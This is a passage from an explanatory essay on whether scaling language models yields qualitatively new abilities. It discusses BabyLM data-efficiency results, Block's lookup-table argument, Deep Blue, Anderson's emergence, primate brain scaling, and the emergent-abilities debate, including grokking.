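B cancels, and the saving in data is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann's exponents before rounding were α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 2.05^2.73, or about 7.1. Patel rounds the answer to 10. Since A, B and E have dropped out, the saving is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. A network with only 20 times the parameters, as in the comparison with the brain, would still need about a quarter of the data.

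Adding parameters saves more data for a model trained past the compute-optimal ratio, because its limited size accounts for more of its loss. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If the refitted formula held for it, a version with infinitely many parameters would reach the same loss with 1.4 trillion, about one-eleventh as many. That is still about 2,600 times as much language as Frank's heaviest reader takes in by age 20.

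The derivation assumes that the network reads its text only once and that the training method stays the same. It also applies the formula where it fits worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, and it is unclear why. An enormous network trained on little text would have even fewer tokens per parameter, so the real saving under this method could be smaller than sevenfold.

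Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. That may be right, but the calculation supports only the narrower claim that extra parameters can't close the gap if the rest of training stays the same.

### BabyLM: training on a child's supply of words

Researchers can make a fairer comparison by giving a network about as much language as a child gets and testing what it has learned. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held yearly since 2023, does this. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track, using their own collection of text or the organisers'. The organisers' larger collection has 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia, and the rest comes from other conversations (Charpentier, Choshen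 and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model may see in training, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. This allows ten passes over the full budget. Models in the 2024 contest had improved with more passes, which favoured teams with more computers. The organisers also consider it implausible that a child encounters the same input dozens or hundreds of times. The 2026 call, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new multilingual track.

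Models trained on little text do well on grammar. The main test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the model should give the correct sentence the higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trains both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the best models came within 2.5 percentage points of people on grammar. In 2025, some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained on vastly more text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. This kind of grammar is therefore mostly not what frontier models need trillions of tokens for.

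BabyLM models do worse on knowledge of the world. In one test, the model must pick which of two continuations is more plausible in a given situation, so guessing would score 50%. The best score in 2024 was 58.4%.

The newest results, for models trained on 10 million words, are similar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries on the public scoreboard as it stood on 8 September 2026. The entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. They scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%. On a test of keeping track of objects moved between boxes, they scored between 17% and 29%, where guessing among the five answers would score 20%. An AI system called Qiushi Engine developed the leading entry, choosing the methods and running the experiments itself. That entry averaged 42.25 over nine measures,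 and the best from a rival team averaged 41.80.

Language models have gaps even in grammar. *A retrospective analysis* reports that models fail in similar ways at forming questions whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million. For questions with words such as "what" and "who", more data did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

Machines may need more data partly because they learn from texts such as Wikipedia rather than the language children hear. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small networks on transcripts of what children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said, recorded from the children's viewpoint. With all 2.8 million tokens, a version of GPT-2 scored 67% on a simple grammar test. It scored between 50% and 51% on tests of world knowledge and of whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of its category, where guessing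 would score 50%. Networks made better progress on meaning and world knowledge when trained on dialogues that GPT-4 had written in the style of talk with children. The transcripts contain far less language than most toddlers hear and leave out what the child was looking at, so the results don't settle whether the kind of text matters, but they give no sign that children's language offers this type of network an advantage.

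Adding pictures or conversation has not closed the gap either. In 2024 no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, and in 2025 the only entry did worse than the baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the design of that track was partly to blame. They also ran a contest in which small networks learned from a larger model's feedback, which is a poor substitute for a parent's. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 from text alone.

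The gap may also not be a fixed ratio. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If children learned only by accumulating exposures at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when a child's age doubled. He found values from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times.

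Networks that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of κ near 1, meaning that each further word taught them no more than steady accumulation would predict. Children's learning might speed up because their memory and processing mature, or because the language they already know helps them work out the rest. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which also reflect how talkative a child is, and it can't separate these causes. Still, the finding suggests that children get better at learning as they learn, an improvement that standard pretraining on this amount of text does not produce.

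### Learning from a few examples in the prompt

Large models do learn fast after training. A user can define a word or show a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model will apply them immediately without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning or few-shot learning. A current model can use "schmister" correctly after reading Marcus's definition, so that objection of his no longer holds.

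Components called induction heads are part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and raise the probability of whatever followed it there, so a pattern that has appeared once can influence the next prediction. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that these heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They considered testing the BabyLM models through prompts but concluded that the training data were too limited for robust in-context learning. By Patel's count, 2.5 billion tokens is more than 12 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Yet Frank notes that a child who has heard comparatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

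In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the view that the amount of data a model needs for training may not matter to someone using the finished model. How efficiently the model learns within a session matters more to that user, and this has clearly been improving as developers do more reinforcement learning. Many employees need six months to become useful. If a model could hold six months of experience in its context window, the text it can work with at once, it might learn a job without further training.

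Patel has doubts about this. What a model learns in a session disappears afterwards unless someone trains it into the parameters, and an ever-growing record of past sessions would become unmanageable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on longer ones. Patel took this as a hint that learning from short tasks doesn't carry over freely to long ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he names how quickly people master unfamiliar video games as a key remaining difference from AI. He also says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

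### One costly lesson, shared by every copy

Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If a model is trained on 200 trillion tokens and then serves a billion sessions, that is 200,000 training tokens per session. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads about that much in a week.

Training this inefficiently works only where data are plentiful. Developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task, each with its own copy of the software, as often as they like. They can't send a thousand copies through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write programs, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build replicas of websites to train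 on, but not of an election, a court case or the first ten years of a company. In such work each attempt may take months or years and happen only once, so a learner has to learn from few examples.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that, despite the data gap, he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research is full of tasks that a computer can score and repeat, so the companies' plan to automate it first could work even though the models need so much data.

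## What "qualitative progress" can mean

The two theories of scaling laws do not settle whether a larger network does new things or does the same things with fewer errors. The answer depends partly on what "new" means. People in this dispute use "qualitative" in at least four senses and often switch between them. Adding three-digit numbers can illustrate all four.

(A) A new skill appears in behaviour, meaning that the system succeeds at a task on which earlier systems failed or did no better than guessing. For example, a new model gets most three-digit sums right when earlier models got nearly all of them wrong.

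(B) The system does a task by a new kind of internal process. For example, a model now adds numbers digit by digit and carries, whereas earlier models recalled sums they had seen.

(C) Researchers contribute a new idea, such as a better way to represent digits. The gain comes from the method, so it would remain if the old and new methods had the same data, parameters and compute.

(D) The system generalises in a new way, solving problems that differ in kind from its training data, which earlier systems could not do. For example, a model trained only on numbers of up to three digits adds ten-digit numbers.

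The critics' argument uses several of these senses. Premise (2), that the gains came without new concepts, is about C. Premise (3), that more inputs yield only more of the same ability, can be about A, B or D, depending on the critic. Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers tested D, and he inferred from the networks' failure that they had no variables, which is a claim about B. A critic who argues that the system can do nothing new because nobody had a new idea has moved from C to A, and needs a separate argument for that step.

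### A machine that remembers every conversation

There are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers. A computer that stored the sum of every pair would add any two three-digit numbers correctly but would have no answer for 1,000 + 1. Compared with a computer that stored only a hundred of the sums, it has made a great deal of progress in sense A and none in senses B or D.

The philosopher Ned Block made the same point about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In an hour-long Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, and Block imagined programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a line, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and replies with its next line. The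 machine would pass the test, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

This machine has A without B or D. It can discuss anything, but it finds its replies the same way as a machine with a much shorter list. It doesn't generalise, since every conversation it can handle is already on the list, and it runs out of replies after an hour.

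Nobody could build Block's machine. Block started from an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, and arbitrarily assumed that 10^15 of them make sense. A 100-sentence conversation then has (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible versions, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a counterexample can refute a definition even if it is only conceivable.

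For language models, however, the size of the list matters. The 12 trillion words used to train the largest Llama 3 model would make 600 billion 20-word sentences. Even if they were all different, they would be only 0.06% of the 10^15 sentences Block guessed. If his guess is anywhere near right, a model that replies sensibly to all kinds of sentences can't be looking most of them up.

Showing that a model is not a lookup table doesn't show that it works as a person does. Block also suggested a machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s. That program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so a sentence about someone's father would bring up a stock question about fathers. Many mixtures of memory and tricks lie between a complete list and a general method, and the model could be one of them.

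Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. If that is right, good enough tests of behaviour could show whether the machine is intelligent without anyone examining how it works inside.

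A new process isn't necessarily better. Block describes Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He objects only to the process his machine uses, which substitutes memory for intelligence.

Some researchers have a milder version of this worry about real networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that a network often has several separate mechanisms for one function, when ideally it would reuse a single one, and that these mechanisms interfere with others that should be independent. For instance, a network might draw a face's left and right eyes using unrelated mechanisms. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most present learning algorithms are likely to produce networks with these flaws, because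 well-organized solutions are rare among all the solutions to a problem. Two networks could then give identical outputs and still differ in sense B, and the difference might show only when someone tried to teach them something else.

### Deep Blue and its old ideas

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Beating the champion in a match was a new skill in sense A, but the method was old. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that chess programs still followed a design Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. The program looks at every legal move, every reply and so on to a certain depth, and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming each player will choose the best move available.

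Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, originally wanted to see what would happen if he made an earlier type of machine a thousand times faster. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine's 480 chips examined 126 million positions a second on average in the longer searches of its 1997 match against Kasparov. Kasparov examined about two a second, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001).

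Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov. An earlier version examined 50 to 100 million positions a second but lost to him by 4 to 2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, the part that scores positions. The number of features it could recognise, such as a trapped piece or an exposed king, rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Whether this counts as progress in sense C depends on how big an idea has to be to count. The new features involved no new principle of computing, but people had to think of them, and adding chips would not have produced them.

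Deep Blue also shows that a machine with few new ideas can depend heavily on old ones. It used alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If the program looks at the best moves first, this roughly doubles the depth it can search in a given time. Hsu calculates that for a program examining 40 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue did, pruning can make the search up to 40 billion times as fast. Deep Blue was only about 180 times as fast as Deep Thought, the team's machine of the late 1980s. The recent gains came largely from hardware and chess knowledge, but the hardware would have been nearly useless without a decades-old idea. Premise (2) could be true of deep learning in the same limited way.

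Progress can also occur in C without the other three. Chinchilla's lower loss came from a new idea about how to divide compute, and the result gives no evidence of a new kind of internal process. Similarly, a new network design might reach Chinchilla's loss with half the compute and produce a model with the same skills. That would be a discovery, but the gain would be one of degree in every sense except C.

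### Anderson's "More Is Different"

People who think that quantity can turn into quality often cite an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025) traces this use of Anderson to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called abilities "emergent" if larger language models have them and smaller ones lack them. Their general definition of emergence came from the tradition of Anderson's essay: a qualitative change in behaviour that results from quantitative changes in a system.

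In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. He argued that the behaviour of a large collection of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behaviour of a few. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, and biology obeys those of chemistry, but each needs concepts that the science below it doesn't have.

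His simplest example is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits at the top of a pyramid above three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics are the same for both sides of the hydrogen triangle, so a state that never changes can't have the nitrogen on only one side. The nitrogen passes through the triangle and back, flipping the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed the flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. Living things make sugar that always twists the same way, so a chemist has to know which way a molecule twists, even though the underlying laws don't favor either direction.

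Anderson called this broken symmetry. The same laws apply throughout the series, but beyond a certain size the symmetry no longer helps describe the molecule. In very large systems the change can be mathematically sharp, as when a liquid freezes into a crystal. It can also be very hard to foresee. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, for 30 years before they explained it.

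This refutes one quick argument against deep learning, that a larger network contains only more of the same parts and so can do only more of the same things. Sugar and ammonia both consist of atoms but behave differently. But Anderson's examples don't show that any particular system will change in kind as it grows. Twice as much gas in twice the space, for example, behaves the same way. A change in kind also doesn't have to be useful, as when enough cars on a road produce a traffic jam. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones.

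It's also unclear which sense of "qualitative" Anderson supports. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that researchers on language models have misread him. It takes "different" to mean that a large system has a shorter description of its own, which predicts its behaviour without referring to its parts. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. Such a description doesn't have to appear suddenly. On this reading, the relevant evidence would be a new and simpler organisation inside the network, which is close to B, rather than a jump in test scores, which is A.

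They also point out that a crystal gets its structure from simple interactions among identical atoms. Training, by contrast, adjusts each of a network's parameters separately to fit data that people produced, so the network's structure may come from the data. This weakens the parallel with physics, though the network might still organise the data it takes in.

Krakauer and colleagues also require a system to adapt its methods to new purposes before they call it intelligent. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic but can't adapt any of them in this way. Physicists did so when they carried the inverse square law from gravity over to electricity and sound. Such reuse combines B with D. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had not been shown to be capable of it.

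### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

The human brain may be a case of quantity turning into quality. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by breaking tissue down into a uniform mixture and sampling it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as large. A 1.5-kilogram brain should therefore have 93 billion neurons by the primate rule and 12 billion by the rodent rule. The human brain has about 86 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* later found that the balance between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the rest of the brain also fits the primate pattern.

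Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. If people differ from other apes mainly in having about three times as many neurons, organized in the same way, then more of the same would have led to algebra and written law. That would cast doubt on premise (3), at least for brains.

Herculano-Houzel thinks it increasingly likely that people differ from other animals in the combination and extent of their abilities rather than in kind, and that the benefit of extra neurons grows steeply, perhaps with thresholds, so that a steady increase in neurons can produce what looks like a jump in ability. This view would weaken a different part of the critics' argument, the assumption that human intelligence differs in kind from what scaling can produce, because she sees only a difference of degree between human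 intelligence and that of other animals.

One objection is that a count of neurons leaves out how they are arranged. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which is probably related to the elephant's control of movement and sensation, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. The total therefore can't explain ability by itself.

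The human cortex also fits the rule less well than the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel's formula predicts 25 billion neurons there, but she reports 16 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so the size of this shortfall is uncertain.

*Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that the reorganisation of the brain was at least as important as its growth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes a human cortex with more areas, and more varied ones, than other primates have. If these arrangements had to evolve separately, they are evolution's equivalent of C, and the brain is an example of a new design. If they came about because the brain grew, they are an example of scale producing B. The same source suggests that small changes in gene regulation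 may have contributed to the brain's size by prolonging growth before birth, but this doesn't settle how the new areas arose.

Another objection is that much of human ability comes from language and culture. People had brains of about today's size long before anyone invented writing, so a larger brain can't by itself account for algebra or written law. Language lets people learn from one another's experience, and a large brain without it might have achieved far less. Brain growth and culture may not be separate causes. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain evolution as a set of cycles that reinforce one another, some within a lifetime and others across generations. The brain is therefore poor evidence that scaling language models would succeed through scale alone, though this objection doesn't show that scaling them must fail, since they train on the written products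 of culture.

The analogy also applies only to network size, since more neurons correspond, very loosely, to more parameters. A child doesn't get thousands of times as much experience as a young chimpanzee, so the comparison gives no reason to think that more data leads to new abilities. At best, the primate brain makes it plausible that a larger network could differ in sense A or D without a new basic design.

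### Evidence for each sense

A falling loss doesn't establish progress in any of the four senses. Each sense needs its own kind of evidence, and each kind has a typical weakness.

| Sense | Evidence that bears on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A: new skill | Scores of smaller and larger models on the same task | A strict pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden |
| B: new internal process | Study of the calculations inside the network | A process that researchers can describe in one task may not operate in others |
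| C: new idea | Comparison of old and new methods with equal data and compute | An old idea may be what makes the extra compute useful |
| D: new generalisation | Problems of a kind absent from the training data | The training data may contain similar problems that nobody noticed |

As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Some researchers have proposed this as a sign of emergence. But Krakauer and colleagues point out that fitting a straight line or a simple curve to data can produce the same pattern, so the shape of the error curve is weak evidence of what is happening inside a network. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because it examined the weights of an image network directly. At the peak of the error, a statistical profile of those weights changed from an exponential curve to a power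 law, which suggests that the network's internal organisation had changed.

D is hard to test for a different reason. Marcus knew that his networks had never seen an odd number because he had chosen every training example himself. Nobody has read the trillions of words used to train a frontier model, so a problem that looks new to the person who sets it may closely resemble one in the training data.

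## Emergent abilities: whether smooth gains produce sudden new skills

A scaling law describes an average over a great deal of text, and a single skill may improve differently. On some tasks, language models from several families did no better than guessing below a certain size and much better above it. If those jumps are real, they count against the critics' third premise, at least for new skills in behaviour (sense A). Researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring.

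### The jumps of 2020 to 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the best-known cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Such an ability can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. Many of their cases come from tests of few-shot learning, in which the model is given examples in the prompt. The table lists the smallest model in each family that clearly did better than guessing.

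| Skill | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

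"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also classes as emergent some techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat asking for a direct answer on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP.

These figures are now out of date. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with about 16 times as much compute as the largest PaLM. The thresholds were already falling in 2022. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and design changes as possible reasons. Researchers first got models to follow written instructions at 68 billion parameters, and soon afterwards at 11 billion with a different type of network.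 A threshold therefore applies to one family of models and its training, and a much smaller model may have the same skill a year later.

The word-meaning test in the last row of the table bears on the critics' argument. GPT-3 failed it at every size. Its developers suspected the design and suggested training a network that reads text in both directions. Google kept the one-directional design and enlarged PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger model passed. So in at least one case, experts thought a new design was needed when enlarging the existing one was enough. But even the largest models of the time failed dozens of other tasks in the same collections, and Wei and colleagues allowed that some abilities might never emerge, especially on tasks far from anything in the training data.

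### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from strict scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

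| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer that must be entirely correct, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected mistakes but adds only about 11 points to the score. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 removes only one and a half more mistakes but adds almost 50 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model with an accuracy of 0.50 would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to lack the skill entirely. Since p equals e^(−loss), where the loss is the average over the answer's tokens, a loss that falls along a smooth power law can produce a score that stays flat and then rises sharply.

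Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct them, and this score improved steadily with size. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance. Success fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

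Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their cases. BIG-Bench used 39 main scoring methods, and the reported jumps appeared under only four. Over 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple choice with a full point or nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image networks where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

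The argument explains the arithmetic results well, but it has gaps. The mistakes in one answer are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge. Four models are also too few to show that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores anyway. Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem of exact scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss was falling while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

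### Thresholds that remain under finer scoring

One reply is that the arithmetic is correct but doesn't matter. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of a user who asks for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the model to an athlete in training, whose jump height rises steadily but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning tasks often consist of many steps in a row, and one bad step can ruin the result.

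This is a good reply if the question is what a model can do. A program that crashes on one bad line is useless, so a model that writes steadily fewer bad lines can go from useless to useful as a programmer. That is progress in sense A, but it gives no reason to think the successful model works by a different process. A critic can still say it makes the same kind of guesses with fewer errors.

Another reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring is gradual. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared the models' scores with their pretraining loss instead of their size. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues tested them on 12 sets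 of questions at intervals throughout training.

On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one trained on less. Du and colleagues attribute the thresholds to difficulty. A reading comprehension test used nearly the same multiple-choice format as MMLU but showed no threshold, so the format is unlikely to be the cause.

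They then scored the two exam sets more finely, by the probability that the model gave to the right option. This too stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. They also tried the Brier score, the measure that had made LaMDA's jumps vanish when Schaeffer and colleagues applied it. For each question, it adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% scores

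(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

while a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 merely by becoming less sure of itself. In Du and colleagues' experiment the Brier score fell smoothly before the threshold, but no model did better than 0.75 until it got there. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA may have had the same cause, so a smooth curve can be as misleading as a sudden one.

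They did not score the mathematics problems in this finer way, so exact scoring could still explain those two thresholds. Their figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokens, so it cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. They also say that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed. For much more capable models, the main evidence is Pachocki's account of OpenAI's own models.

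### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Even an improvement that looks smooth in hindsight may surprise everyone when it happens. Wei points out that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. Breaking a task into simpler steps might make progress easier to predict, but Windows on Theory objects that people often don't know the steps until someone has solved the task.

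Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on examples of one task. They noticed that after fine-tuning, models begin to succeed at a higher loss than they otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning examples move the threshold further. They fitted the formula

threshold loss = k × (log D)^α + C

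where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to early and late versions of one model with 3 billion parameters, which was at or near chance on all four test tasks. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and every forecast came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. On MMLU and the school mathematics problems, the method worked with about a quarter of the compute used to train the first model that succeeded. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed about half. They also tried a hard programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that success would begin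 at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody has trained a model on which this could be checked.

A warning that covers only a fourfold increase in compute is short when developers may multiply compute by ten or more between models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) extended this range by giving the models hints. In the simplest version, the prompt includes the first part of a correct solution, or a solution with some words hidden. In another, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. With enough help, even very small models solve some problems, so their scores rise above zero and the researchers can extrapolate from the trend.

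They found that more help and more compute act in much the same way. With the level of help H and the logarithm of compute C, accuracy roughly follows an S-shaped curve in the single sum

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where the three βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the score of a model with 10^23 on the school mathematics problems. It solved 25.9% of them, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

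This is the best evidence so far that a jump can be predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute. It weakens the part of the definition of emergence that concerns surprise, though the skill is still new. But van Adrichem and colleagues were forecasting models that already existed, on problems with known solutions. Their main results also leave out families in which no model scored above zero, so it is unclear how often the method would predict a skill that never appears. The method also can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

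### New processes inside the network

Evidence of a new process (sense B) has to come from inside the network, and researchers have two well-studied examples.

One example is the induction head, which helps models learn from their prompts. An attention head is a part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier tokens. Suppose a text mentions a town called Ambleford, which the model reads as the tokens "Amble" and "ford", and "Amble" later appears again. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "ford" carries the record "preceded by Amble". At the second "Amble", a head in a later layer looks for a token with that record, finds "ford" and makes it more probable as the next token. This works even for names that weren't in the training data, so it is a general rule rather than a stored pair of words. It normally needs two layers,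 because the later head uses the record that the earlier one wrote.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, in the models they studied, these heads formed within a short period early in training. As they did, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier parts of a passage to predict later ones, and the falling loss curve showed a small bump. Networks with one layer had neither the heads nor the sudden improvement, but they improved too when the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could do the matching. In small networks, switching the heads off also weakened the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

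Induction heads are an example of a new process that ordinary next-token training produced without anyone programming it. They appeared during training in tiny networks as well as large ones, so they support the claim that more training can change how a network works, but give little reason to expect a further change each time developers build a larger model.

The other example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that with 97 numbers, 90 + 10 gives 3. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible division problems and tested it on the rest. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but its answers to the test problems remained close to guesswork until about step 100,000. It then began to improve, and it answered nearly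 all of them correctly after close to a million steps.

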